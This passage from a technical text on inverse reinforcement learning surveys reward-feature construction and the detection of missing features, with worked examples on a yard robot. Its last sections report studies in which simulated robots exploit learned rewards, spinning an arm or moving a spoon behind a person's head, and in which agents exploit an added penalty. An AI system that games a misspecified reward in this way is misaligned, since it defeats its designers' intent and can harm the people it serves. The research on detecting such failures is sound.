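A longer list of features is more likely to contain the right ones, but it also leaves more weights that the demonstrations can't determine. Several methods therefore start with a long list, or with raw measurements of the state, and use the demonstrations to choose which features to keep or build. The simplest of these methods combine yes-or-no components that the designer supplies.

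### Combining supplied components

The yard's interaction feature, "entering mud while carrying a load", joins two components with an "and". A designer may suspect that such conjunctions matter but not know which ones. For each component, a conjunction can include the component, its negation or neither, so M components allow 3ᴹ conjunctions, which is 59,049 for ten components.

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) search this space by alternating two steps. The optimisation step looks for rewards, one per state, that make the demonstrations optimal and stay as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. The fitting step then grows a regression tree on those rewards, splitting the states by one component at a time until the states in each branch have similar rewards, and prunes splits that hardly improve the fit. Each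 final branch, or leaf, is a conjunction and becomes a feature for the next round.

In the yard, the tree might first split on mud and then split the muddy moves on whether the robot has a load. With the weights fitted earlier, its three leaves would have rewards of −1 for a dry step, about −1.3 for mud without a load and about −2.7 for mud with one. A component that made no difference, such as the colour of the cell, would not appear in the tree.

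Levine and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway with two expert drivers. The "lawful" driver doesn't speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" doesn't speed near police cars. The table gives their results for the lawful driver. Boosting is a rival method that adds decision trees as new features to a linear maximum-margin model.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from the expert's expected counts | Average speed |
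|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| Constructed conjunctions | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosting, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosting, starting from all components | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear maximum-margin | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

The methods differ more than the first column suggests. The linear maximum-margin model's misprediction rate is only four percentage points higher than that of the constructed conjunctions, but its car soon slows to the lowest speed and stays there. Average speed can also mislead. Boosting from the speed feature matches the expert's average exactly, but its car sometimes speeds in the right lane, which the expert never does.

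Levine and colleagues attribute boosting's failure to irrelevant components, which boosting cannot remove. Its trees also learn only from the difference between the demonstrated path and the current best path, whereas the optimisation step in Levine and colleagues' method uses every state.

### Putting a prior on the combinations

A tree places each state in exactly one leaf, so when several properties affect the reward separately, it needs a leaf for every combination of them. If mud, rain and closeness to the wall each have their own penalty, a tree needs eight leaves, while a weighted sum needs only three features and a constant.

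Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let conjunctions share components. Their prior, the probability they give each possible set of conjunctions before seeing any demonstrations, favours small sets. Its main part is the Indian buffet process, with components as customers and conjunctions as dishes. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier components in that conjunction, and starts α/m new conjunctions on average. With α = 1, 128 components produce about 5.4 conjunctions on average. The prior also negates each component with probability 1/2, and a separate on/off variable can exclude a component from every conjunction.

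The algorithm then changes the list a little at a time. It might flip a negation, move a component in or out of a conjunction, propose a new conjunction or adjust a weight. It accepts or rejects each change based on the prior and on how probable the change makes the demonstrated actions. Testing a new reward requires solving the planning problem again, which takes more computation than any other step. For predictions, Choi and Kim average the reward over all the sampled lists. To show the features to a reader, they pick the most probable list, because lists of different lengths can't be averaged.

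They tested the method on *objectworld*, a grid of 1,024 cells scattered with coloured objects. The components had the form "the nearest object of this colour is less than j cells away". The true reward was +1 within three cells of colour 1 and two cells of colour 2, −2 near colour 1 but not colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The method found four features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
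| Near colour 1, not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, within nine cells of colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not within nine cells of colour 3 | 0.51 |

The first two are exactly the conditions in the true reward. The other two include colour 3, which is irrelevant. In cells near colour 1 but not colour 2, the learned reward is −18.82 if colour 3 is within nine cells and −11.02 otherwise. A designer can see this mistake in the table and test it by moving the colour 3 objects. Levine and colleagues' tree produced 21 features on the same problem, which would be much harder to check, and its policies earned less true reward.

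Choi and Kim also fitted their model to 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco. The components were road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way status and turn angle.

| Method | Turns predicted | Share of route predicted, by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy, components only | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights set by counting visits | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Bayesian method, components only | 85.0% | 46.9% |
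| Bayesian method, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the fairest estimate of what the conjunctions add. On routes, the gain is 1.8 percentage points, but the two figures have standard errors of 0.9 and 0.7, so the gain could be partly chance. More of the improvement over the maximum-entropy model came from changing the fitting method than from changing the features.

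One learned rule penalises every turn on a highway except a slight right, which is how drivers take an exit. Another penalises roads with speed limits above 40 miles per hour, which Choi and Kim attribute to the trips being short, 2.27 miles on average. Weights fitted to such short trips would probably underestimate how much a driver likes highways on a long journey.

### Ranking a list of candidates

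Conjunctions need components, and somebody has to decide that "less than three cells away" is worth considering. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generate candidates directly from the state variables instead:

1. List every state variable and every product of two variables, including squares. With d variables, this gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, so the four variables of CartPole, a simulated cart balancing a pole, give 14.
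2. Estimate how common each state is by placing a smooth bump on every state in the demonstrations and averaging the bumps.
3. Multiply these densities along each demonstration, and take the logarithm of the result as the demonstration's label.
4. For each candidate, compute the correlation r between its feature counts and the labels. With N demonstrations, its score is F = r²(N − 2)/(1 − r²). Keep the candidates with the highest scores.
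5. Fit the weights of those features with the maximum-entropy method, using reinforcement learning to estimate the expected counts.

Squares and products of the state variables matter because the variables' averages don't show how they vary. A pole that stands still and one that swings equally far to both sides have the same average angle but different average squared angles. Matching the expected values of all the candidate features matches the means, variances and covariances of the state variables.

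Step 4 relies on the maximum-entropy formula, in which a trajectory's log-probability is w·f(τ) − log Z. If Z is constant, trajectories with higher returns have higher log-probabilities, so features that matter should correlate with the labels.

The table shows the average true reward of the resulting policies over ten test runs. The Pendulum task is to swing a rod upright, and the Acrobot task is to swing a two-link arm above a line.

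| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random candidates | −847 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 92.9 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 114.7 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 454.9 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The selected features did well on all three tasks, but they clearly outperformed the full list of candidates only on CartPole. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that the full list failed there because of noise and accidental correlations. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the full list performed about as well, though the selected features produced policies that visited states closer to the expert's.

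The form of the candidate features may also have contributed. CartPole's true reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls, but no weighted sum of the 14 candidates is constant. A learned reward can then easily become negative near the upright position, which would cause termination bias. The score of 8.4 fits this explanation, since a cart that is always pushed in one direction drops its pole after about nine steps. Acrobot describes each joint by a sine and a cosine, whose squares add up to 1, so its full list can express the true reward of −1 per step exactly. Adding a feature equal to 1 at every step to the CartPole candidates would be a simple way to test this explanation.

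#### What the ranking measures

Step 3 multiplies the densities as if the states of a trajectory were independent. They aren't, since where the robot goes next depends on where it is. Suppose the yard robot takes the long route on seven trips out of ten. The ten trips contain 64 visits to cells, of which each cell on the upper row has 7 and each of the three cells on the short route has 3. The start and the goal are the same for both routes and cancel, which leaves

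(7/64)⁵ for the long route and (3/64)³ for the short one.

These products make the short route 6.6 times as probable as the long one, although the robot took the short route less than half as often. Each extra cell multiplies the result by a number below 1, so the labels penalise long trips, and muddy trips look more probable than dry ones. The error doesn't arise on Pendulum, where all episodes have the same length, but it can arise on Acrobot, where episodes end as soon as the arm reaches its target.

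Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, replace this step in a follow-up. They estimate the probability of each state given the previous one:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)].

For the yard, this gives the correct 70% and 30%. Both versions still have a problem, because Z is a sum over trajectories from a particular start, and the demonstrations start in random states, so Z varies between them. A robot that starts next to the goal and one that starts at the far end of the yard may both take their best route almost every time. Their trajectories are then about equally probable given the start, but have very different feature counts. Comparing only demonstrations with similar starts would reduce this error.

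Scoring the candidates one at a time can also reject a feature that matters. Suppose four routes through the yard have (steps, muddy cells) counts of (3, 2), (4, 1), (5, 0) and (7, 0), and each step and each muddy cell adds −1 to the return. The returns are then −5, −5, −5 and −7. If each route is one demonstration, labeled with its exact log-probability, steps score F = 6.75 and mud scores only 0.75. Mud correlates positively with probability because the least probable route is dry. Fitting both features together would recover the true weights, but a designer who kept only the top feature would lose mud. Baimukashev and colleagues chose to score features separately because a joint regression overfits when there are more candidates than demonstrations. They later fit the weights jointly, but only for the features kept after the ranking.

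#### Results on simulated robots

The follow-up added products of three variables. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables, this gives 1,139 candidate features, and the method selected 12. The follow-up also added poor trajectories from a briefly trained policy and gave them low labels, so the ranking partly measured how well each feature distinguishes expert trajectories from poor ones.

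| Robot | State variables | Hand-picked | Better of two adversarial methods | Selected | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | −389 | 2,236 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 5,514 | 6,806 |

The adversarial methods learned a reward network with 609 parameters from the same small sets of 100 to 150 demonstrations. The selected features did better than these methods on every task, though only narrowly on HalfCheetah. Their apparent advantage over the expert on Ant is well within the variation between runs. The comparison leaves out a model with all the candidate features, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection and how much from allowing squares and products.

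The learned reward is a formula that a person can read and edit. Its largest term for HalfCheetah is 1.59 times the forward velocity, which is also what the true reward mainly measures. Doubling that coefficient raised the average velocity from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the average to 0.09, although velocities varied a lot within each condition. Other terms, such as one variable multiplied by the square of another, have no obvious meaning. Baimukashev and colleagues haven't tested the method on real robots or human demonstrations.

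### Letting the data shape the reward

Instead of choosing terms for a formula, a designer can assume only that similar states have similar rewards. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, take this approach. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it needs a measure of how similar two states are. A common choice is

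k(s, s′) = exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(φⱼ(s) − φⱼ(s′))²),

where λⱼ controls how relevant feature j is. If two cells differ by 2 in one feature and are otherwise equal, their similarity is 0.14 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 0.01. A feature with a λ near zero drops out.

Levine and colleagues' method learns rewards only at a set of chosen reference points, such as the states the demonstrator visited, and learns the relevances at the same time. It infers rewards for other states from their similarity to these points. This amounts to placing radial basis functions on the visited states and learning their widths from the data. The return remains a sum over steps, so the earlier recursions still work.

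In Choi and Kim's tests on objectworld, the Gaussian process did as well as their conjunctions when the demonstrations were optimal, and worse when the demonstrator chose a random action 20% of the time. The Gaussian process did slightly better on their highway task. Its relevances show which features matter, but they don't show that colour 1 is good near colour 2 and bad elsewhere.

A deep network can learn a reward from the raw state. The gradient has the same form as for a linear reward, with the summed derivatives of the reward with respect to the network's weights in place of the feature counts. If the network's last layer is linear, its inputs are learned state features, and the return is a weighted sum of their counts. Such a network can represent many rewards that fit the same few demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022)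 gives the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. One demonstration would fit a preference for avoiding laptops, keeping the cup upright or following curved paths.

#### Distance as a reward

A recent alternative keeps the designer's features and changes how they combine. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward of a state as −½d², where d is the distance from its feature vector to a learned target θ. With ordinary distance,

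−½‖φ(s) − θ‖² = θ·φ(s) − ½‖φ(s)‖² − ½‖θ‖².

This is a linear reward plus a feature ‖φ(s)‖², whose weight is fixed at −½, and a constant penalty for each step. In hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance, the formula no longer splits into one term per feature, so each feature's effect depends on the others.

On objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic reward had a smaller loss than a linear reward, a neural network and the version with ordinary distance, including when the objects moved to new places. Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors walking around 13 exhibits in a Los Angeles museum. Their 15 features were the distances to the exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. The hyperbolic reward predicted the paths best, with 15 parameters compared to the network's 1,601. But there were only 26 recorded paths, and the test set contained four of them.

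The fitted reward also linked pairs of exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach. The linear reward couldn't show such links, because without interaction features it treats every exhibit separately. A linear reward with products of distances would have been a more informative comparison. Objectworld similarly favours non-linear rewards, because the linear model received raw distances and no thresholds. The results are therefore a good reason to try interactions, but weaker evidence for hyperbolic distance. The model also can't adjust each interaction independently, because it has 15 parameters for 78 pairs of exhibits.

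### Teaching one feature at a time

A network trained on demonstrations has to learn both the features and the person's trade-offs between them from the same data. Bobu and colleagues separate the two tasks. A person teaches a feature by moving the robot from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, which produces a *feature trace*. In the yard, the step and mud counts miss closeness to the wall. Someone could teach that feature by leading the robot from the wall to open ground a few times.

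The network learns a feature from the order of the states in a trace, so the person doesn't need to give exact values. If state s comes before s′, the feature should be higher in s. The network trains on all such pairs with the same formula as for comparisons of trajectories, using φ(s) − φ(s′) as the difference. A trace of 31 states, about the average in the experiments, gives 465 pairs. A second part of the training objective encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the person has taught every feature, the robot fits one weight per feature to a few ordinary demonstrations.

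On a real robot arm, an expert needed only four traces to teach simple features such as height above the table. A more complicated feature, closeness to two objects and the space between them, took more. The robot's state contained the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations at once was difficult because of accidental correlations, so Bobu and colleagues gave the network only one kind of input at a time, which meant a person still had to choose which.

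A written instruction could help with that choice. "Keep the cup away from the laptop" mentions the laptop but not the table, so a language model could use it to propose a *mask* that hides the table's position from the network. But people may leave out what seems obvious. If the instruction doesn't say to keep the cup upright and the mask hides the cup's tilt, the network can't learn that tilt matters, however many demonstrations it gets. The designer should therefore test a proposed mask, like any other list of features, on demonstrations not used for fitting.

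#### How well beginners taught

Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, each giving ten traces per feature. They used a mouse because the pandemic prevented work with the real arm. Their features had far lower errors than untrained networks, and the errors didn't differ significantly from those of the expert's features (p = 0.096), though a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

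Bobu and colleagues compared rewards built from taught features with rewards that a deep network learned from demonstrations, measuring how far each was from the true reward.

| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by beginners |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature, with the others known | Better than the deep network | Better than the deep network |
| Every feature | Better than the deep network | No reliable difference |

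When learning everything, the robot with taught features had up to ten traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the network had 10 to 30 demonstrations. The network caught up only when the true reward depended on height above the table alone. The comparison with beginners favoured the network, whose demonstrations all came from an expert on the real arm. Still, the result makes sense because a reward made of three imprecise features contains all three errors, whereas one imprecise feature added to correct ones does less damage.

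In every experiment, the true reward was a weighted sum of the known features and the features people were asked to teach. The study therefore shows that people can convey a feature once they know which one to teach. It did not test what happens when someone teaches the wrong feature, such as distance from the laptop when they care about spilling the drink.

### Which method to use

No experiment compares all these methods on one task, so the last column of the table describes what was tested for each method and does not rank them.

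| Method | What the designer supplies | How readable the result is | Test of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions from a tree | Components, demonstrations | Explicit rules, sometimes many | A new stretch of highway |
| Bayesian conjunctions | Components, demonstrations | A short list of rules | New object layouts, held-out taxi trips |
| Ranked polynomials | State variables, 100 to 200 demonstrations, a simulator | A formula, in the follow-up with 10 to 20 terms | New starting positions in the same task |
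| Gaussian process | Features, demonstrations | Relevance of each feature | New object layouts |
| Deep network | Raw state, many varied demonstrations | Hard to read | Poor on new arm positions when several features mattered |
| Hyperbolic distance | Features, demonstrations | One target value per feature, with effects that interact | New object layouts |
| Feature traces | Raw state, about ten traces per feature, a few demonstrations | Named features, each one a network | New arm positions and a moved laptop |

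For the yard, a designer who can list mud, load, rain and cell colour would do best with conjunctions, because there are few components and a wrong rule is easy to spot. Ranking polynomials better suits a robot that records continuous quantities such as wheel speed and tilt, provided the designer adds a step feature and checks whether the candidates just below the cutoff improve the fit. Traces are more practical than either method when people can recognise a property, such as how threatening an approach looks, but can't write a formula for it.

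Even a short list of features can leave their weights undetermined, so the designer should repeat the rank check on the features that remain after any of these procedures. For example, if a polynomial list for Acrobot keeps the squared sine and squared cosine of both joint angles, each joint's pair sums to 1, and demonstrations cannot determine how to divide weight between the two sums.

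## Finding missing and irrelevant features

Before designers can teach or construct a missing feature, they have to notice that one is missing. Checking how well the model fits the demonstrations may not help, because a model with the wrong features can reproduce all of them.

Suppose a learner watches a demonstrator in a house with the same layout as the yard. The short route enters three cells before the goal, two of them muddy and one in a bedroom. The demonstrator doesn't mind mud, but gives a reward of −3 to entering the bedroom and −1 to each step. The true returns are −6 for the short route and −5 for the long one, so a maximum-entropy demonstrator takes the long route on 73% of trips.

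The learner has features for steps and mud but none for the bedroom. With the step weight fixed at −1, it fits a mud penalty of c = 1.5, which also gives 73%. It then has to choose between two routes in a second house:

| Route | Non-goal cells | Muddy cells | Bedroom cells | True return | Return with c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Bedroom | 4 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −4 |

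The learner detours around harmless mud and drives through the bedroom, which loses 4 per trip. Keeping a range of weights would not prevent this. If the demonstrator always took the long route and the learner assumed this was optimal, it would infer only that c is at least 1, and the bedroom route scores higher for any c above 0.5. All the remaining weights lead to the wrong route, because no weights on steps and mud can express the true reward.

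The irrelevant mud feature also hides the missing one. If steps were the only feature, with the same fixed weight, the model would predict the long route on only 12% of trips. The designer would notice the gap between 12% and 73% and look for an explanation.

### How much an unseen feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the danger from features that a learner cannot see. They scale the true weights w* to length 1 and describe the learner's view by a matrix A, so that the learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The teaching risk is

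ρ = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

A vector v with Av = 0 is a difference in feature counts that the learner cannot detect. When some features are hidden from the learner, the risk ρ is the length of the part of w* that covers them. In the house, the weights on steps, mud and the bedroom are (−1, 0, −3), or (−0.32, 0, −0.95) after scaling to length 1. Hiding the bedroom feature gives a risk of 0.95, hiding the step feature gives 0.32, and hiding the mud feature gives 0.

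If the learner matches the demonstrator's visible counts to within ε, its true expected return differs from the demonstrator's by less than

ε/σ + ρD,

where D is the largest distance between the expected counts of any two policies. The number σ is the least by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to the hidden directions, and it equals 1 when the learner sees a plain subset of the features. To derive the bound, we split the difference in counts into a visible and a hidden part. The visible part has a length below ε/σ and costs at most that much. The hidden part has a length of at most D and costs at most ρ per unit of length. Better imitation shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

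For example, suppose the first house also has a route through five dry cells, one of them in the bedroom. This route has the same step and mud counts as the long route, so a learner could match the demonstrator's long trips perfectly by driving through the bedroom every time, and lose 3 per trip. However, the bound applies only where the learner is matching demonstrations, so it does not cover the second house, where the learner has none.

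Haug and colleagues tested the measure on simulated grids with 100 block features, giving learners random views of between 1 and 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is often pessimistic. They then had a teacher add the feature that reduced the risk most in each round. Over 100 random grids, this consistently beat adding random features and came close to a much slower method that simulated the learner's next round with every candidate.

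A missing feature also changes which demonstrations are useful. In one example, a corridor of five cells has rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise only the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. The learner could match the visit counts it can see equally well by alternating between the two cells at the left-hand end, where it would average −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst behaviour that matches the counts averages −0.25.

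Computing ρ requires the true weights, so an observer cannot use it to discover that a feature is missing. It is more useful to an owner who can say roughly how much each feature matters and wants to know which sensor to install first.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if ρ is above 0, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This would make missing features easy to detect, but the proof assumes that the achievable expected counts form a region with a smooth boundary. A finite set of routes gives a region with corners. In the first house, the long route is optimal whenever c is at least 1, even though the risk is 0.95.

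### When no weights explain the demonstrations

The first house is difficult because mud and the bedroom always occur together. A third house has four routes of equal length. Each has either two muddy cells or none and either one bedroom cell or none, with one route for each combination. The demonstrator avoids the bedroom on 95% of trips and takes muddy and clean routes equally often. The average mud count is 1, the same as for random choices, so the fit gives c = 0 and predicts each route 25% of the time, even though the demonstrator is very consistent.

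Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this symptom into a test. They fix the length of w at 1 and add a separate confidence β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β w·f(τ)).

In an ordinary maximum-entropy fit, β is the length of the weight vector. The robot computes a probability for every combination of w and β instead of keeping only the best fit. If low values of β are the most probable under every w, the robot concludes that none of its features explain what the person is doing.

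Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The robot considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people demonstrated | Was the feature on the list? | Result from all twelve demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights, β around 1 |
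| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Lowest β under all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Low β, slightly higher for the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Correct weights, fairly high β |

Pooling the results partly hides a failure in the third row. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed away from the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short path past the laptop, and their demonstrations correctly produced low confidence. The test therefore needs demonstrations that fit the missing feature but none of the listed ones, which the first house cannot provide.

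In the fourth row, single demonstrations could cause a false alarm. The table feature summed the distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, so the robot treated their demonstrations as noisy. The feature was on the list, but its sum didn't match what people understood by "close to the table".

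Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to people who push the arm to correct it. The robot compares each push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so the robot updates the weight on height. If a mostly sideways push lowers the cup, the robot changes that weight much less. In a study with another twelve people, this method brought the robot closer to the intended path when the correction concerned an unknown feature (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference otherwise. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task. The robot still lacked the feature they were trying to correct. A later method by Bobu and colleagues asks the person for feature traces when the robot detects that a feature is missing.

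Bobu and colleagues point out that low confidence can come from either a missing feature or a wrong model of the demonstrator, and that their test cannot distinguish the two. Skalse and Abate give examples of the second problem: people are often sensitive to risk, and many discount the future hyperbolically, but standard models assume neither. Learning the demonstrator model and the reward together does not easily solve this. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that a learner that favours the simplest joint explanation always has degenerate solutions available.

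High confidence is also weak evidence that no features are missing if the reward is very flexible. With enough features, some combination will explain almost any single demonstration, so the designer needs many varied demonstrations before the test can reveal a missing feature.

### Comparing counts that the model did not fit

A maximum-entropy fit is guaranteed to match only the counts of the features on its list, so the designer can look for a missing feature by measuring another property of the demonstrations and comparing it with the model's prediction. In the third house, the demonstrator enters the bedroom 0.05 times per trip, but the fitted model predicts 0.5.

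The difference, −0.45, is the gradient for a bedroom feature added with a weight of zero, so adding the feature would improve the fit. The designer can test many candidate features this way without refitting the model for each one. With ten trips, the standard error of the bedroom count under the fitted model is 0.16, so a difference of 0.45 is hard to attribute to chance. But a designer who tests 20 irrelevant candidates and flags any difference larger than two standard errors should expect about one false alarm.

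The test misses anything the designer doesn't think of measuring. It also misses the bedroom in the first house, because the mud model correctly predicts that the demonstrator enters it on 27% of trips. A difference between the demonstrator's behavior and the model's predictions may also mean that a listed feature has the wrong form. If the demonstrator's reward includes one penalty per muddy trip and the model's includes a penalty for each muddy cell, the model can match the average number of muddy cells and still predict the wrong number of muddy trips.

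### Fitting again in a changed environment

If the features are right, the same demonstrator should produce about the same weights everywhere. In the second house, the demonstrator takes the hall on 98% of trips. Refitting the mud penalty there gives c = −1.5, which would mean the demonstrator likes mud. The estimates from the three houses are 1.5, −1.5 and 0, and only the third fit looks bad by itself. With 100 trips in each of the first two houses, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is about 0.4, so chance cannot explain a change of 3.

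The new environment should separate features that usually occur together, so more houses with muddy bedrooms would not help with the robot's problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin, and the designer can distinguish the two only by moving the coin.

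Changed weights show that something is wrong, but a missing feature is only one possible cause. The estimates would also change if the designer used a count instead of a presence feature, if the step weight was fixed at the wrong value, or if a second demonstrator had different tastes. The designer can add the suspected feature and check whether the estimates now agree. With a bedroom feature added, the weights (−1, 0, −3) fit all three houses.

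### Planning with weights that the data left open

Adding the bedroom feature doesn't immediately solve the problem in the first house. If b is the penalty for the bedroom, the 73% of long trips determines only that

2c + b = 3.

The rank test from earlier would reveal this. The penalty could come entirely from mud (c = 1.5, b = 0), entirely from the bedroom (c = 0, b = 3), or partly from each. If neither c nor b can be negative, the worst possible return in the second house is −6 for the hall route and −7 for the bedroom route. A learner that chooses the route with the better worst case correctly takes the hall.

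*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this kind of caution for rewards that a designer writes by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence of which behaviour is good in the environment the designer had in mind. In one version of the method, the robot computes the feature counts it would expect from following the written reward in that environment. It then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to those counts as if they came from demonstrations. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes.

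If a feature never appeared in the training environment, the inference leaves its weight as uncertain as before. The robot draws a sample of weights that fit and chooses

the trajectory τ that maximises the minimum of w·f(τ) over the sample.

In the experiments, the training grid contained dirt and grass, and 5% of the test grid was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, because the designer had not penalised lava. The cautious robot mostly avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, so the data didn't determine how to divide the weight between them. In the test, lava looked like the target on one sensor and like grass on the other. The cautious robot usually went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

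The method also worked without a lava indicator, when the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and the written reward was a weighted sum of them. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Once the classifier has labelled a lava cell as a target, the features no longer show that the cell is unusual. Caution helps when the weights on the available features are uncertain, but it cannot make up for information missing from those features. In the first house, for example, the step and mud features alone would not give a learner any basis for caution about the bedroom.

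Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the learner scores each route in the second house by its return minus that of the bedroom route. The bedroom route then scores 0 under all weights, while the hall route scores −2 if mud is to blame and +4 if the bedroom is, so the bedroom route has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average feature counts from the training environment worked best. With that reference point, the learner chooses the hall route again, because every weight vector that fits the first house gives the average trip there the same return. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension of the method, describes comparing each state with a set of baseline features.

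Caution can lead the learner to choose a worse route. If the second house had another route through five clean cells outside the bedroom, its return would be −5 for certain. The cautious learner would take it and get a return 2 lower than the hall's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like. They suggest using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, and in the house one question about mud would be enough.

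### Optimising the reward before trusting it

A reward can pass a test on held-out data and still produce terrible behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between trajectories in each of three simulated robot tasks, using a known true reward to determine which trajectory was preferred. It then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

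| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45 under the learned reward and the good one scored 3.4, so the error was in the reward itself.

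In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Even a small weight can cause this behavior. Suppose a wheeled robot's reward includes 0.02 times its wheel speed, and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5. In that data, the extra term is at most 0.1 per step and rarely changes which trajectory looks better. But a robot that discovers how to spin its wheels at a speed of 500 gains 10 per step from the same term.

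Tien and colleagues found that the reaching robot did better the more irrelevant inputs they removed. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, because its main error came from using a relevant feature in the wrong form. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward lowering the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. As a result, moving the spoon behind the person's head scored higher than feeding them.

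A designer also shouldn't delete a feature just because the robot could manage without it. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from both the reward network and the policy, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot didn't need that feature to feed someone, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. But without the food's position, the reward network couldn't learn from the comparisons that spilling food was bad.

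Adding one feature, an indicator for a successful scratch, greatly improved performance on the scratching task. Using more data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs had all failed, even though the inputs contained everything that defined a scratch, including information from the previous step.

These results come from comparisons. A maximum-entropy fit to demonstrations is partly protected against the same error. If speed is one of the features, constant spinning in the training environment would produce a large mismatch in feature counts, and the fit would lower the weight on speed. This protection ends when the designer freezes the weights and moves the robot to another environment.

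The designer should therefore optimise the learned reward in a simulator and watch the resulting behaviour before using the reward. It is a warning sign if this behaviour scores far above the demonstrations or has feature values well outside their range, and the designer can check both without the true reward. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data is not a reliable substitute for watching the behaviour. When Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty, the agent exploited it too, which made its performance worse.

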